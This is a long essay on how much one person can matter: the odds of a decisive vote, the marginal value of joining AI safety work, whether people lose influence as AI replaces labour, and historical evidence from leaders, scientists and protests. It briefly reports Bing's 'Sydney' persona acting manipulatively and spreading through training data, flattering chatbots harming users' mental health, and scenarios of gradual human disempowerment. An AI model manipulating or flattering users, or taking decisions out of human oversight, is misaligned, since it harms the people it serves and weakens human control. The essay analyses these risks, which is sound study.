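Elections provide the best measurements of a small chance of changing an outcome, because polls and past results show how close a contest is likely to be. No single vote has ever decided an American presidential election, so nobody can estimate the chance of casting a deciding vote by counting past cases. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) showed that statistical forecasts can be used to estimate it.

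American presidential candidates win electoral votes state by state. Your vote decides the election only if the winner needs your state and the vote there would be tied without you. The chance of this is the probability that your state is needed multiplied by the probability of a tie if it is. For example, if your state has a 10% chance of being needed and would then have a 1 in a million chance of a tie, you have a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election.

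A week before the 2008 US presidential election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin used forecasts for each state to estimate the chance that one vote would decide it (*What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, 2009). Voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado had the best chance, at about 1 in 10 million. The average across the country was 1 in 60 million.

Those chances can be large enough to justify voting. Suppose the better candidate would be worth $100 to the average American. With 300 million Americans, the total is $30 billion, so a vote is worth $3,000 to the country if it has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, and $500 if the chance is 1 in 60 million. Parfit made a similar argument using a less favourable estimate of 1 in 100 million. The calculation works because a larger electorate makes each vote less likely to decide the election but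 increases the number of people who benefit. It assumes that the voter knows which candidate is better.

*A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (Gelman, 2024) describes a simpler estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord for elections without an electoral college. It requires only the number of voters, *n*, the underdog's chance of winning, *p*, and the assumption that the probabilities of different results rise to a single peak and then fall. About *n*/2 of the possible vote counts give the underdog victory, and their probabilities add up to *p*. If the peak is on the favourite's side, a tie is at least as likely as any of those counts, so its probability is at least *p* ÷ (*n*/2), or 2*p*/*n*. With a million voters and an underdog who has a 30% chance of winning, the probability of a tie is at least about 1 in 1.7 million.

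A known lead reduces the value of a vote, just as known slack reduces the value of a letter. If the underdog has only a 0.1% chance of winning, the minimum falls to 1 in 500 million. Gelman makes a similar point about California, where 15 to 20 million people were likely to vote in 2024 but the chance of a tie was far below 1 in 20 million.

Organisers can have more influence than individual voters. A reader of Gelman's post recalls that Al Franken won Minnesota's 2008 Senate race by 312 votes out of about 2.8 million. Anyone who persuaded 313 Franken supporters to vote instead of staying at home changed the result, although no single voter did.

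### Helping without being pivotal

Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, rejects the assumption that an act must have a chance of being pivotal to be useful. Writing before the 2016 American election, Nefsky expected many people to vote for Hillary Clinton because they thought a vote made some progress towards electing her. Nefsky thinks these voters had understood something important, even though they didn't imagine that the winner would depend on them.

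Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, explains that on Nefsky's account an act can help bring about an outcome when the outcome might fail to happen partly because too few people act, and might happen partly because enough do. Suppose passengers on a leaking ship are bailing out water with buckets. If infallible pumps will start in time to save the ship anyway, the bailing is superfluous. But if there are no pumps and the ship might or might not sink, each bucket can help, even if no single bucket determines whether the ship sinks.

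This account would also cover harms that have no threshold. Kagan considers a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which adds too little current for the victim to notice, and argues that such a machine is impossible. The victim would deny being in pain with every switch off and complain of agony with every switch on, so the victim's answer must change at some switch in between. Nefsky doesn't think arguments like this show that every case has a threshold. If a case has none, no act in it has any chance of being pivotal, but an act could still help.

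Nefsky's account helps someone who asks what the point of writing a letter is, but it is less useful for someone deciding between writing a letter and changing careers. Nefsky accepts that the strength of the reason to help depends on how much is at stake, how large a contribution the act could make, and how open the outcome is. Asker objects that in large, complicated cases these factors can make the reason very weak. For example, if new laws are much more likely than shoppers to end factory farming, one person who stops buying chicken has a small chance of making a small contribution.

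Asker's objection seems right, so people who want to compare ways of helping still need rough probabilities. Nefsky's view of duty is easier to apply. On this view, people have an obligation to help often enough over the years, but not every time they could.

### One more person in a field

The numbers in this example are illustrative because we lack good data on the effect of a career. Suppose 2,000 people are working to prevent an AI disaster that would kill everyone, and doubling their number would lower the chance of disaster by one percentage point. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling achieves the same reduction. The next 2,000 people would then lower the risk by one percentage point, but it would take another 4,000 to lower it by one more. Diminishing returns of this kind are plausible if people start with the most promising projects.

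When the field grows from *N* people to *N* + 1, the chance of disaster falls by 0.01 × log₂((*N* + 1)/*N*). With 2,000 people already in the field, the reduction is about 0.0000072, or 1 in 139,000. If someone else would have done half of the newcomer's work anyway, the reduction is about 1 in 277,000.

Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were at the start.

| Assumption | Reduction in the chance of disaster from one more person |
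|---|---|
| Starting assumptions, with no replacement | 1 in 139,000 |
| Half the work would have happened anyway | 1 in 277,000 |
| Nine-tenths of the work would have happened anyway | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Doubling the field lowers the risk by 0.1 points | 1 in 1.4 million |
| Doubling the field lowers the risk by 5 points | 1 in 28,000 |
| The field already has 20,000 people | 1 in 1.4 million |
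| The field has only 200 people | 1 in 14,000 |
| The next 2,000 people all contribute equally | 1 in 200,000 |

Assuming logarithmic returns affects the estimate less than the other assumptions do. It makes the next person about 44% more valuable than the average newcomer, whereas high replaceability, a small effect from doubling, and a crowded field each reduce the estimate by a factor of ten. If all three apply, the estimate is 1 in 139 million, lower than the average American's chance of deciding the 2008 election. If instead the field has only 200 people, doubling it lowers the risk by five points, and nobody else would have done the newcomer's work, the estimate is about 1 in 2,800.

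The effect of doubling is probably the hardest of these to estimate, because it depends on the size of the risk and how much additional research could reduce it. Another researcher may achieve almost nothing if companies will ignore any finding that costs them money, or if the field has plenty of recruits and too few people to supervise them. People also differ greatly in ability, and a newcomer who is five times as productive as expected would have roughly five times the expected effect.

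The smooth curve is an average over many possible thresholds like those in Kagan's example, because nobody knows where the thresholds are. Most researchers' work won't determine whether a disaster happens, but one more experiment might reveal a flaw just before a company releases a model.

Since about 8 billion people are alive, lowering the chance that AI kills everyone by 1 in 277,000 saves about 29,000 lives on average. Even a reduction of 1 in 139 million saves about 58. These are large numbers for one career, but they assume that the newcomer does more good than harm.

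### When the act may do harm

Suppose an act has a probability *q* of helping and otherwise does equal harm. Its expected effect is (2*q* − 1) times the full benefit. If *q* is 60%, only a fifth of the benefit remains, so 1 in 277,000 becomes 1 in 1.4 million. If *q* is 50%, the expected effect is zero, and if *q* is lower, it is better not to act. If the harm would be twice the benefit, the act needs more than a two-in-three chance of helping to be worth doing.

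Information about the direction of an effect can therefore be very valuable. Raising *q* from 55% to 65% triples the expected benefit. Someone planning a project may gain more from a month spent choosing a version that is more likely to help than from a month spent making the project 10% bigger.

Every action carries some doubt about whether it will do more good than harm. If you help an elderly woman across the road, you delay her and yourself by a few seconds. That changes whom each of you meets and may eventually affect which children other people conceive. One of those children might start a war. Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that such effects don't fade with time and are very unlikely to cancel out exactly. But for every story in which helping the woman leads to a war, an equally plausible one has the war result from refusing to help her. The unforeseeable effects therefore cancel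 out in expectation, so it is reasonable to decide based on the effects you can foresee.

Greaves thinks other cases are much harder, and calls the problem they pose complex cluelessness. In these cases, there are particular reasons to expect an act's unforeseen consequences to be good, particular reasons to expect them to be bad, and no clear way to weigh the two. One example is donating to a charity that distributes bednets to protect people from malaria. Charity evaluators estimate how many young children the nets save. But saving children also affects the size of the population, and people disagree about whether a larger population is good or bad. Those effects could outweigh the ones the evaluators count. We have no reason to think the arguments on each side are equally strong, so they don't cancel out the way the stories about the war do.

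AI safety work can create the same difficulty. A researcher who makes a model more reliable may prevent accidents but may also help the company sell the model and raise money to train a more dangerous one.

Greaves considers the possibility that people in this position shouldn't settle on a single probability. Suppose the evidence is consistent with any probability from 45% to 70% that a project will help, and that it would otherwise do an equal amount of harm. Its expected effect could then be anything from 10% of the full harm to 40% of the full benefit. A permissive rule allows any option unless some alternative is better according to every probability in the range, so you may either start the project or leave it alone. A strict rule allows an option only if no alternative is better according to any of those probabilities, so it allows neither choice.

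Greaves allows that simply settling on one probability and acting on it may turn out to be right. People choosing a career will often have to do something like this, because staying out of the field also has uncertain effects. But they can reasonably prefer projects whose likely harms are small or easy to reverse.

### Why a worthwhile act can feel pointless

A person who lowers the chance of disaster by 1 in 277,000 will almost certainly see the same outcome as if they had done something else. In the illustrative example, 2,000 people joining at once would lower the risk by only one percentage point. If the disaster never happens, it may be impossible to tell whether any of them prevented it. Whether the work is worth doing depends on the small chance multiplied by the number of lives at stake, though the person doing it will probably not notice any effect.

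People also struggle to feel the difference between two very small chances, because both may seem like zero. Gelman points out that one in a million and one in a billion can call for different decisions. A one-in-a-million reduction in the chance that everyone dies saves 8,000 lives on average, while a one-in-a-billion reduction saves eight.

Some people will still think it unreasonable to devote a career to a 1 in 277,000 chance. Parfit's engineers face small risks every day, so ignoring those risks would eventually lead to a catastrophe. The AI transition will happen only once, so someone could take reactor safety seriously and still reject the argument about careers. But thousands of people face the same choice about their careers, and if they all decide their own chance is too small to matter, nobody will do the work.

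Self-interest is a poor reason to do the work, since someone who lowers everyone's risk of death by 1 in 277,000 lowers their own by the same tiny amount. Parfit similarly argues that a vote's possible effect on the result can't justify the effort if voters care only about themselves, but often can if they care about everyone else. Someone who wants to protect only their own life is right to think they can do very little about AI, but the work may be well worth doing if they also care about the other 8 billion people.

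## Whether people lose influence as AI replaces their labour

OpenAI's staff could bring back their chief executive in 2023 because the company needed them. Striking nurses have power for the same reason, and so do whole populations, because governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Several writers argue that AI will take this power away by making human work unnecessary. If they are right, most people's influence over the AI transition is temporary, and how long it will last matters to anyone deciding whether to act.

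### Why companies and governments look after people

In *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024), the writer Rudolf Laine argues that states treat their citizens well partly out of self-interest. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do most of the work people do.) Laine also credits Enlightenment ideas and the wealth that made helping the poor affordable, but thinks people overlook self-interest. An industrial state needs skilled workers and inventive scientists to compete with its rivals, so it builds schools and allows some freedom. Feudal lords lived off illiterate peasants, so they had no such reason to educate or free them.

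Talented people also have power because money can't easily buy what they do. Rich backers often can't tell who is good, and the best people may care more about their own projects than about a salary. The Wright brothers built their aeroplane with the resources of a bicycle shop and beat Samuel Langley's well-funded team.

Laine expects AI to remove these obstacles. Once an AI system can do a star researcher's job, anyone with enough computing power can run a thousand copies. An investor who now has to find a talented founder could fund hundreds of start-ups run by AI instead. Money could then buy almost any result, and people who began with only talent would have little to sell. Laine fears a society in which nobody can rise through exceptional work, even if a basic income keeps everyone comfortable.

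*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes how people might lose influence as AI replaces their labour. Large companies would first hire fewer junior staff, which is easier than firing people, then lay off juniors and later managers. A company that earns its money from machines has little reason to keep employees happy, and a government that taxes AI companies instead of wages has little financial reason to educate its citizens. Parents might still want human teachers, but nobody with the money to fund schools would gain by doing so.

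Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist these incentives for a long time, and they propose developing technology that keeps people economically useful. They claim that people's good treatment would come to depend on the goodwill of whoever was in charge.

### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get much of their money from oil or minerals. Countries rich in natural resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine think incentives are a central cause, because a ruler who sells oil needs a road from the wells to the port but gains little from a better school.

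However, such rulers behave very differently from one another. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and both had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

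Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from an autocrat with advanced AI, who could detect plots early and withdraw any concession once the danger passed.

Norway avoided the resource curse through good government. It was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil but that fairly democratic ones did not. This is encouraging for established democracies, but by Laine's count, only about 13% of the world's people live in a liberal democracy.

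Drago and Laine say we will know the intelligence curse is taking hold when government revenues look like those of resource-rich states. This is a poor test on its own, because countries with similar revenue sources can have very different living standards. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining, yet nearly three-quarters of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day.

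The comparison with oil states may also understate the danger. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, and they have a reason to develop other industries because oil runs out. A state that ran on AI would have neither protection. But many AI companies sell to ordinary households or to firms that do, so they would lose sales if wages collapsed. Drago and Laine answer that companies and rich individuals could eventually trade mostly with one another. No single company could prevent this by continuing to pay its own workers.

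### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend the argument to culture and the state in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems could not run without human participation.

Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that destroyed its believers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now pass ideas to each other. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts became training data for later models, and a few lines of instructions could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it shows that a cultural pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

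Governments depend on people too. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can use their judgement when a rule would be cruel. A state with automated police and administrators would lose both checks.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why one system might not correct the problems in another. If machines take people's jobs, a government could tax the machines' owners and pay everyone an income. But citizens who once funded the government would then depend on it, which would give the government more power over them.

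At least at first, the winners in Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* are mostly humans who own capital or lead states. Kulveit and colleagues think even these people could lose control, because competition would push them to hand decisions to AI systems that work too fast for anyone to follow. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. Drago and Laine are also more hopeful about solutions, but Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

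*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. The criticism matters less than it did, because AI already does so much, but the most extreme outcomes still require machines that can replace people in nearly every role.

### What might keep people influential

If machine work becomes nearly free, income will go to the owners of whatever still limits production, such as electricity, land or permits, and today's rich may not own those things. As a precedent, Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocrats, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. This is a good objection to Laine's picture of a fixed ruling class. But such a shift would help ordinary people only if they owned what became scarce, and most people don't own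 assets like power stations.

Votes and legal rights don't depend directly on having a job. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. This shows that people can keep political power after they stop working, though pensioners live in states that still need other people's labour. Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to advise them, draft their laws and explain the law. Even so, voters who could still remove a government would be much better off than subjects of an autocrat.

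Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will replace most human work any time soon. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that AI has its effects when people use it, not when a company invents it. Developers have to turn a model into a product, users have to learn how to use it, and organisations and laws have to change. Each step takes time and gives people a chance to influence the result. Adoption can be slow even when the existing technology has obvious drawbacks, as in air traffic control, which still uses technology from the mid-twentieth century. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives the timescale for transformative effects as decades.

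Narayanan and Kapoor think people can choose to keep humans accountable for important decisions through law and professional norms. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to be stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs, and countries will gain more by not having it. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

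### What the 2026 data show

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. The gap had widened steadily over the previous year, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

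Drago and Laine predicted this for the first stage. It is weaker evidence for the later stages, because companies might stop hiring juniors and still need everyone else. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from economists at Stanford's SIEPR, also concludes that AI's overall effect on employment is probably small, though AI may be partly to blame for the tough job market facing new graduates.

Programming is the best test of whether experienced workers are next, because AI is most advanced there and few regulations slow its use. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide the work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and checking and taking responsibility for the result. They think AI has taken over most of the writing but little of the rest. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines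 of code but only 30% more software releases.

Narayanan and Kapoor are also reassured by Federal Reserve economists' finding that employment of software engineers was still growing, though about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. But three years at that rate would leave almost 9% fewer jobs than without AI, which is enough to weaken an engineer's position when asking for a raise.

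Workers can also lose bargaining power before AI is able to replace them. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had done so because of AI they were already using. Narayanan and Kapoor think this shows that executives believe misleading stories, but workers still lose their jobs when the forecasts are mistaken. The finding also fits a prediction by Kulveit and colleagues that firms would stop investing in people's skills once they thought machines would soon have them.

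The labour share, the part of a country's output that goes to paying workers, is a broader measure. Kulveit and colleagues say it stayed at around 60% in the United States for over a century. A long fall below that level would support the economic argument but wouldn't prove it, because high profits can lower the share without machines replacing workers.

The evidence on adoption is mixed too. SIEPR finds that companies have been adopting AI faster, but unevenly. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. But use rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which picked the model automatically. Habits that seem to slow adoption can disappear quickly when a company changes its product.

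### Which observations would decide it

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, finds that experts disagree about jobs because they disagree about when AI will do many work tasks reliably and how strongly the economy will create new jobs. Influence also depends on whether governments and companies still respond to people they no longer need. The table lists observations that would help answer all three questions.

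| What to watch | If people are losing influence | If AI is a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| The employment gap among young workers | It spreads to experienced workers and then to total employment | It stays among new entrants or closes |
| Software releases | They catch up with the growth in code | They continue to lag far behind it |
| The labour share | It keeps falling for years in highly automated industries | It levels off as new jobs appear |
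| Strikes in automated industries | They stop winning concessions | They still win them |
| Spending on schools and health | It falls as taxes on AI companies replace taxes on wages | It holds up |

The first two should change soonest, but they measure demand for workers rather than workers' influence. Strikes and public spending track influence much more closely, but by the time they change, people may have little power left to respond. Rising wages wouldn't show that people will keep their influence. In one economic model that Kulveit and colleagues describe, wages rise while people do the remaining tasks, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. Brookings says in *Research on AI and the labor market* that even solid findings about current AI could soon be obsolete.

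### Whether to hurry

Laine concludes that people should secure good treatment "while we have leverage". If influence is shrinking, a year of effort is worth more now than later. But people also learn by waiting, and acting on a bad plan can do harm.

Suppose a project has a 55% chance of helping and a 45% chance of doing equal harm. If three years of research would raise the chance of helping to 65%, the expected benefit would triple, as the earlier formula shows. Waiting would be better unless the person's influence fell by more than two-thirds over those three years, or about 31% a year. If the research would raise the chance only from 60% to 65%, the expected benefit would grow by half, and acting now would be better if influence fell by more than about 13% a year. Nobody knows the real rate of decline, and these figures ignore any good the project would do in the first three years.

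The evidence from 2026 doesn't show that people's influence is greatest now. Young people trying to enter professions exposed to AI have probably lost some bargaining power already. But Laine notes that AI tools currently make it easier for small teams to start companies, and the tools should also make it easier to start campaigns and research groups. The influence of these small teams could grow for several years before it shrinks.

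People whose power comes from work that AI is learning to do therefore have the strongest reason to hurry. Programmers at AI companies who want to bargain for better safeguards should probably do it soon. Voters have more time, at least in a secure democracy, and a law passed in a hurry may address the wrong problem. Few people foresaw, for instance, that flattering chatbots would harm some users' mental health.

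## What history shows about leaders, scientists and campaigns

The earlier estimate of what one more researcher could do about AI used invented numbers. History has real outcomes, but it rarely shows what would have happened if a particular person had acted differently. A country may grow quickly because it has a good president, or it may keep its president because it is growing quickly. Researchers have addressed this problem by studying chance events, such as a heart attack that killed a leader or a storm that kept protesters at home.

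### Leaders who died in office

China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and by 5.9% a year after his death in 1976. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. These could be coincidences, so Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, collected data on the leaders of 130 countries since 1945 and studied 57 who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. They left out assassinations because assassins may strike when a country is already in trouble. For each death, they compared growth in the five years before and after, and checked whether the change was unusually large for that country.

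The changes in growth were larger than chance would explain. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation above average (better than about five in six) adds roughly 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. After ten years, the economy would be about 16% bigger than under an average leader. Growth didn't rise or fall on average when a leader died, since the successor could be better or worse.

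Jones and Olken found the effect in autocracies, most strongly where the ruler faced no political parties or legislature, but detected none in democracies. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, reached a similar result without relying on leaders' deaths. They shuffled the order in which each country's leaders had served and checked how well the shuffled histories matched the growth figures. Only 3 of 1,000 shuffles matched as well as the real history did, but in countries that had always been democracies, about half of the shuffles did.

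This doesn't prove that a democratic leader has no power. These methods detect differences between leaders, so they would find no effect if democracies kept choosing people of similar quality. The finding is also disputed, and Berry and Fowler acknowledge that Easterly and Pennings used another method and found that leaders differ at least as much in democracies. It is still hard to say which leaders deserve the credit. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) found that few individual leaders had a statistically significant effect on growth.

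Assassination attempts offer another test, because whether they succeed is largely luck. In November 1939, a bomb exploded in a Munich beer hall 13 minutes after Adolf Hitler had left. *Hit or Miss?* (2009), by the economists who had studied leaders' deaths, compared successful and failed attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. Of about 250 attempts in which the attacker used a weapon, 59 killed the leader. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect, and the results for wars were mixed. Part of the gap may come from the failed attempts, since an autocrat who survives one may crack down on opponents.

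Berry and Fowler found little evidence that chief executives affect their firms' performance. However, they measured things like cash flow and return on assets, and a chief executive who had no effect on those could still decide whether to delay a dangerous product. People can control a policy without controlling the economy around it. For example, Berry and Fowler found that American governors affected their states' revenue and federal aid, but found little sign that they affected income or employment.

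This evidence suggests that who runs a frontier AI company matters most when nobody can overrule them. All of it concerns people who already hold power, so it doesn't show what a newcomer could do.

### Fields that lost a star scientist

Scientists have no formal power over their fields, so their deaths are a better test of influence without authority. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared the narrow subfields in which each had worked with similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

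After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Within five years, the newcomers had made up for the loss. Overall output rose by about 5%, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

So even a star is replaceable in terms of the number of papers, but the newcomers' papers were different. The newcomers mostly came from outside the subfield, drew on more recent work and were less likely to cite the subfield's own research. They also produced about 38% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1%. But they worked on the subfield's usual problems and didn't overturn its established ideas.

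The stars don't seem to have kept rivals out deliberately. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on government grant panels, and only three had recently edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous figure. If so, a prominent person can change the direction of a field just by being there, possibly for the worse, so the founders of a small field such as AI safety have a reason to make room for people who disagree with them.

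Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, such as particle physics, where huge teams share expensive equipment. Training frontier AI models is more like particle physics in this way, but research on how to test or understand those models is often closer to the life sciences, with many small groups.

### Protests and rain

The effects of protests are hard to measure because people protest where a cause is already popular. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing places where it rained on the day of a protest with places where it stayed dry, since rain keeps some people at home whatever their politics.

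The Tea Party was a conservative American movement that opposed higher taxes and government spending. On 15 April 2009 it held more than 500 rallies, which drew between 440,000 and 810,000 people. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compared counties where it rained that day with counties where it stayed dry, allowing for how often each place gets rain in April. In the 2010 congressional elections, the Republican share of the vote was about 1.6 percentage points higher in the dry counties. Democrats received about as many votes either way, so the gain came mainly from extra Republican votes.

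If rain on the day of a rally affects elections only by reducing attendance, each additional protester brought in about 12 or 13 Republican votes. That probably overstates each protester's effect, because rain also cut newspaper coverage of the movement that week by a fifth or more, and may make a rally less inspiring for those who attend. The figure is better understood as the benefit of a successful rally divided by the number of extra people there.

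The rallies also helped to build organisations. Dry counties had about 13% more Tea Party organisers the next year, and their 2010 rallies were roughly twice as big as they would otherwise have been. Madestam and colleagues cite interviews in which activists said the founders of local groups had often first met at a protest. This supports the case for building institutions and projects, because the effects of a single afternoon's event lasted at least until the next election.

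Madestam and colleagues also checked whether rain on unrelated days appeared to change votes, which would mean that something other than the rallies was causing the pattern. They tested other dates from 1980 to 2008 and found that rain on none of them had as large a combined effect as rain on the day of the rallies.

Other studies do less well on such checks. Dickens (2025), in *Do Protests Work?*, reviewed five natural experiments on American protests:

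| Protest | Finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | More Republican votes | Rain may matter in ways other than attendance |
| Women's March, 2017 | More votes for female candidates | Rain didn't predict attendance, so the researchers used a mix of other weather measures |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | More Democratic votes | Rain in six of nine comparison periods also seemed to matter |
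| Earth Day, 1970 | More support for environmental spending, and fewer birth defects a decade later | Only one of five pollutants clearly fell |
| Violent civil rights protests, 1960s | Fewer Democratic votes among white people | The setting was unusually tense |

Dickens excluded the Black Lives Matter result and combined the Tea Party and Women's March studies. On average, when an extra 1% of the population protested, the protesters' side gained about 12 percentage points of the vote. To allow for unpublished studies that found no effect, Dickens added a hypothetical null result for each real study. The estimate fell to about 6 points and was no longer statistically significant.

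The review is careful, but it misdates the Tea Party election to 2012 instead of 2010. It also suggests that the rallies raised turnout without changing anyone's mind, although Madestam and colleagues found that people in dry districts were more likely to hold the movement's views. Dickens discloses a donation to a group that organises protests for a pause in AI development. Dickens puts the chance that protests work in some contexts at 90%, which seems reasonable for large peaceful protests, though the size of the effect is much less certain.

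The violent civil rights protests of the 1960s are the clearest example of a backfire. The political scientist Omar Wasow told Science News, in *What the 1960s civil rights protests can teach us about fighting racism*, that peaceful protests tended to produce front-page headlines about civil rights the next day, while violent ones tended to produce headlines with words like "riot". According to PoliSciData, a teaching site that summarises Wasow's research, the Democratic share of the presidential vote was 1.6% to 2.5% higher in counties near peaceful protests. Violent protests in 1968 probably moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, which may have been enough to elect Richard Nixon.

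The evidence that violent protests backfired is stronger than the evidence that peaceful ones helped. Wasow used rainfall to study the violent protests, but for the peaceful ones he could only compare similar counties, and those protests may have happened where opinion was already shifting. The political scientist Ryan Enos also urged caution in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, because the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones and took place near a peak of racial tension.

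When the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen reached the final round of France's presidential election in 2002, huge crowds demonstrated against him. Lagios, Méon and Tojerow (2022), in *Is Demonstrating against the Far Right Worth It?*, used rainfall as a natural experiment to show that larger protests reduced Le Pen's vote. But Jacques Chirac won with 82%, so the protesters almost certainly didn't change who became president. Another study that Dickens discusses found no overall relationship between protests and votes across 30 European countries, though it had no natural experiment.

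Most of these protests were very large, and several had a major party or candidate already positioned to gain votes from them. They are weak evidence about a demonstration of 50 people outside an office, or about a cause that divides both parties.

### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

No natural experiment can show whether a few people could have stopped a dangerous technology, so we have to rely on individual cases, and one of the most relevant is a failure.

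The physicist Leo Szilard began to worry about nuclear weapons in 1933, when he realised that a chain reaction might release enormous amounts of energy. A chain reaction needs an atom that releases more than one neutron when it splits. In early 1939, soon after chemists in Berlin announced that they had split uranium, Szilard and others set out to count the neutrons it released. He asked physicists in the United States, Britain and France to keep their results secret so that Nazi Germany couldn't use them.

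Several colleagues agreed, some reluctantly, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused. They had already published one paper, and they pointed out that news of American work had reached the press. In April they reported that each split atom released between three and four neutrons, more than enough for a chain reaction, though the estimate was too high. That same month, German physicists wrote to their government and army about the possible uses of uranium. Now that the result was public, Szilard's colleagues published too.

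Even if Joliot-Curie had agreed, secrecy probably wouldn't have worked for long. Counting the neutrons was an obvious next experiment, and teams in New York, Paris and Leningrad all did it within a few months. German scientists could have done the same. A successful pact might have delayed the German project by months, which could still have mattered with a war about to begin.

Szilard had more success in 1940. Enrico Fermi had found that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Szilard persuaded him not to publish, and American journals soon began withholding papers on fission. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite that was probably impure and concluded that graphite wouldn't work. The Germans chose heavy water instead, which was scarce and came mainly from one plant in Norway.

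Some accounts treat Fermi's silence as a turning point, but the historian Mark Walker gives it less weight. He argues that German officials knew purer graphite might work but thought heavy water would be cheaper. In 1942 they decided that a bomb couldn't be ready in time to affect the war. Secrecy also had an unexpected drawback. That year the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed they were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

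Szilard also helped bring the bomb closer. In August 1939 he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. Historians disagree about how much the letter mattered, since the committee Roosevelt set up spent little and moved slowly, and a British report in 1941 probably did more to persuade the Americans. Szilard had wanted to keep the weapon out of Hitler's hands, and by 1945 he was petitioning his own government not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving the country a chance to surrender.

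### Pugwash and a channel between enemies

In July 1957, 22 scientists and scholars from both sides of the Cold War met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. One of its organisers, Joseph Rotblat, had left the American bomb project in 1944 after learning that Germany wasn't close to a bomb. The Pugwash Conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Rotblat and have continued long after the deaths of their founders.

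Their best-known achievement concerns missile defence. In the 1960s American scientists argued at Pugwash and similar meetings that defences would make the arms race worse, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. Their Soviet colleagues were sceptical at first. As late as 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Johnson that defensive weapons were a good thing. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences.

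In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that scientists' contacts helped change Soviet policy. The Soviet system made it hard for an outsider's idea to reach the top, but one that did could become policy quickly. This fits the finding that individuals matter more in autocracies.

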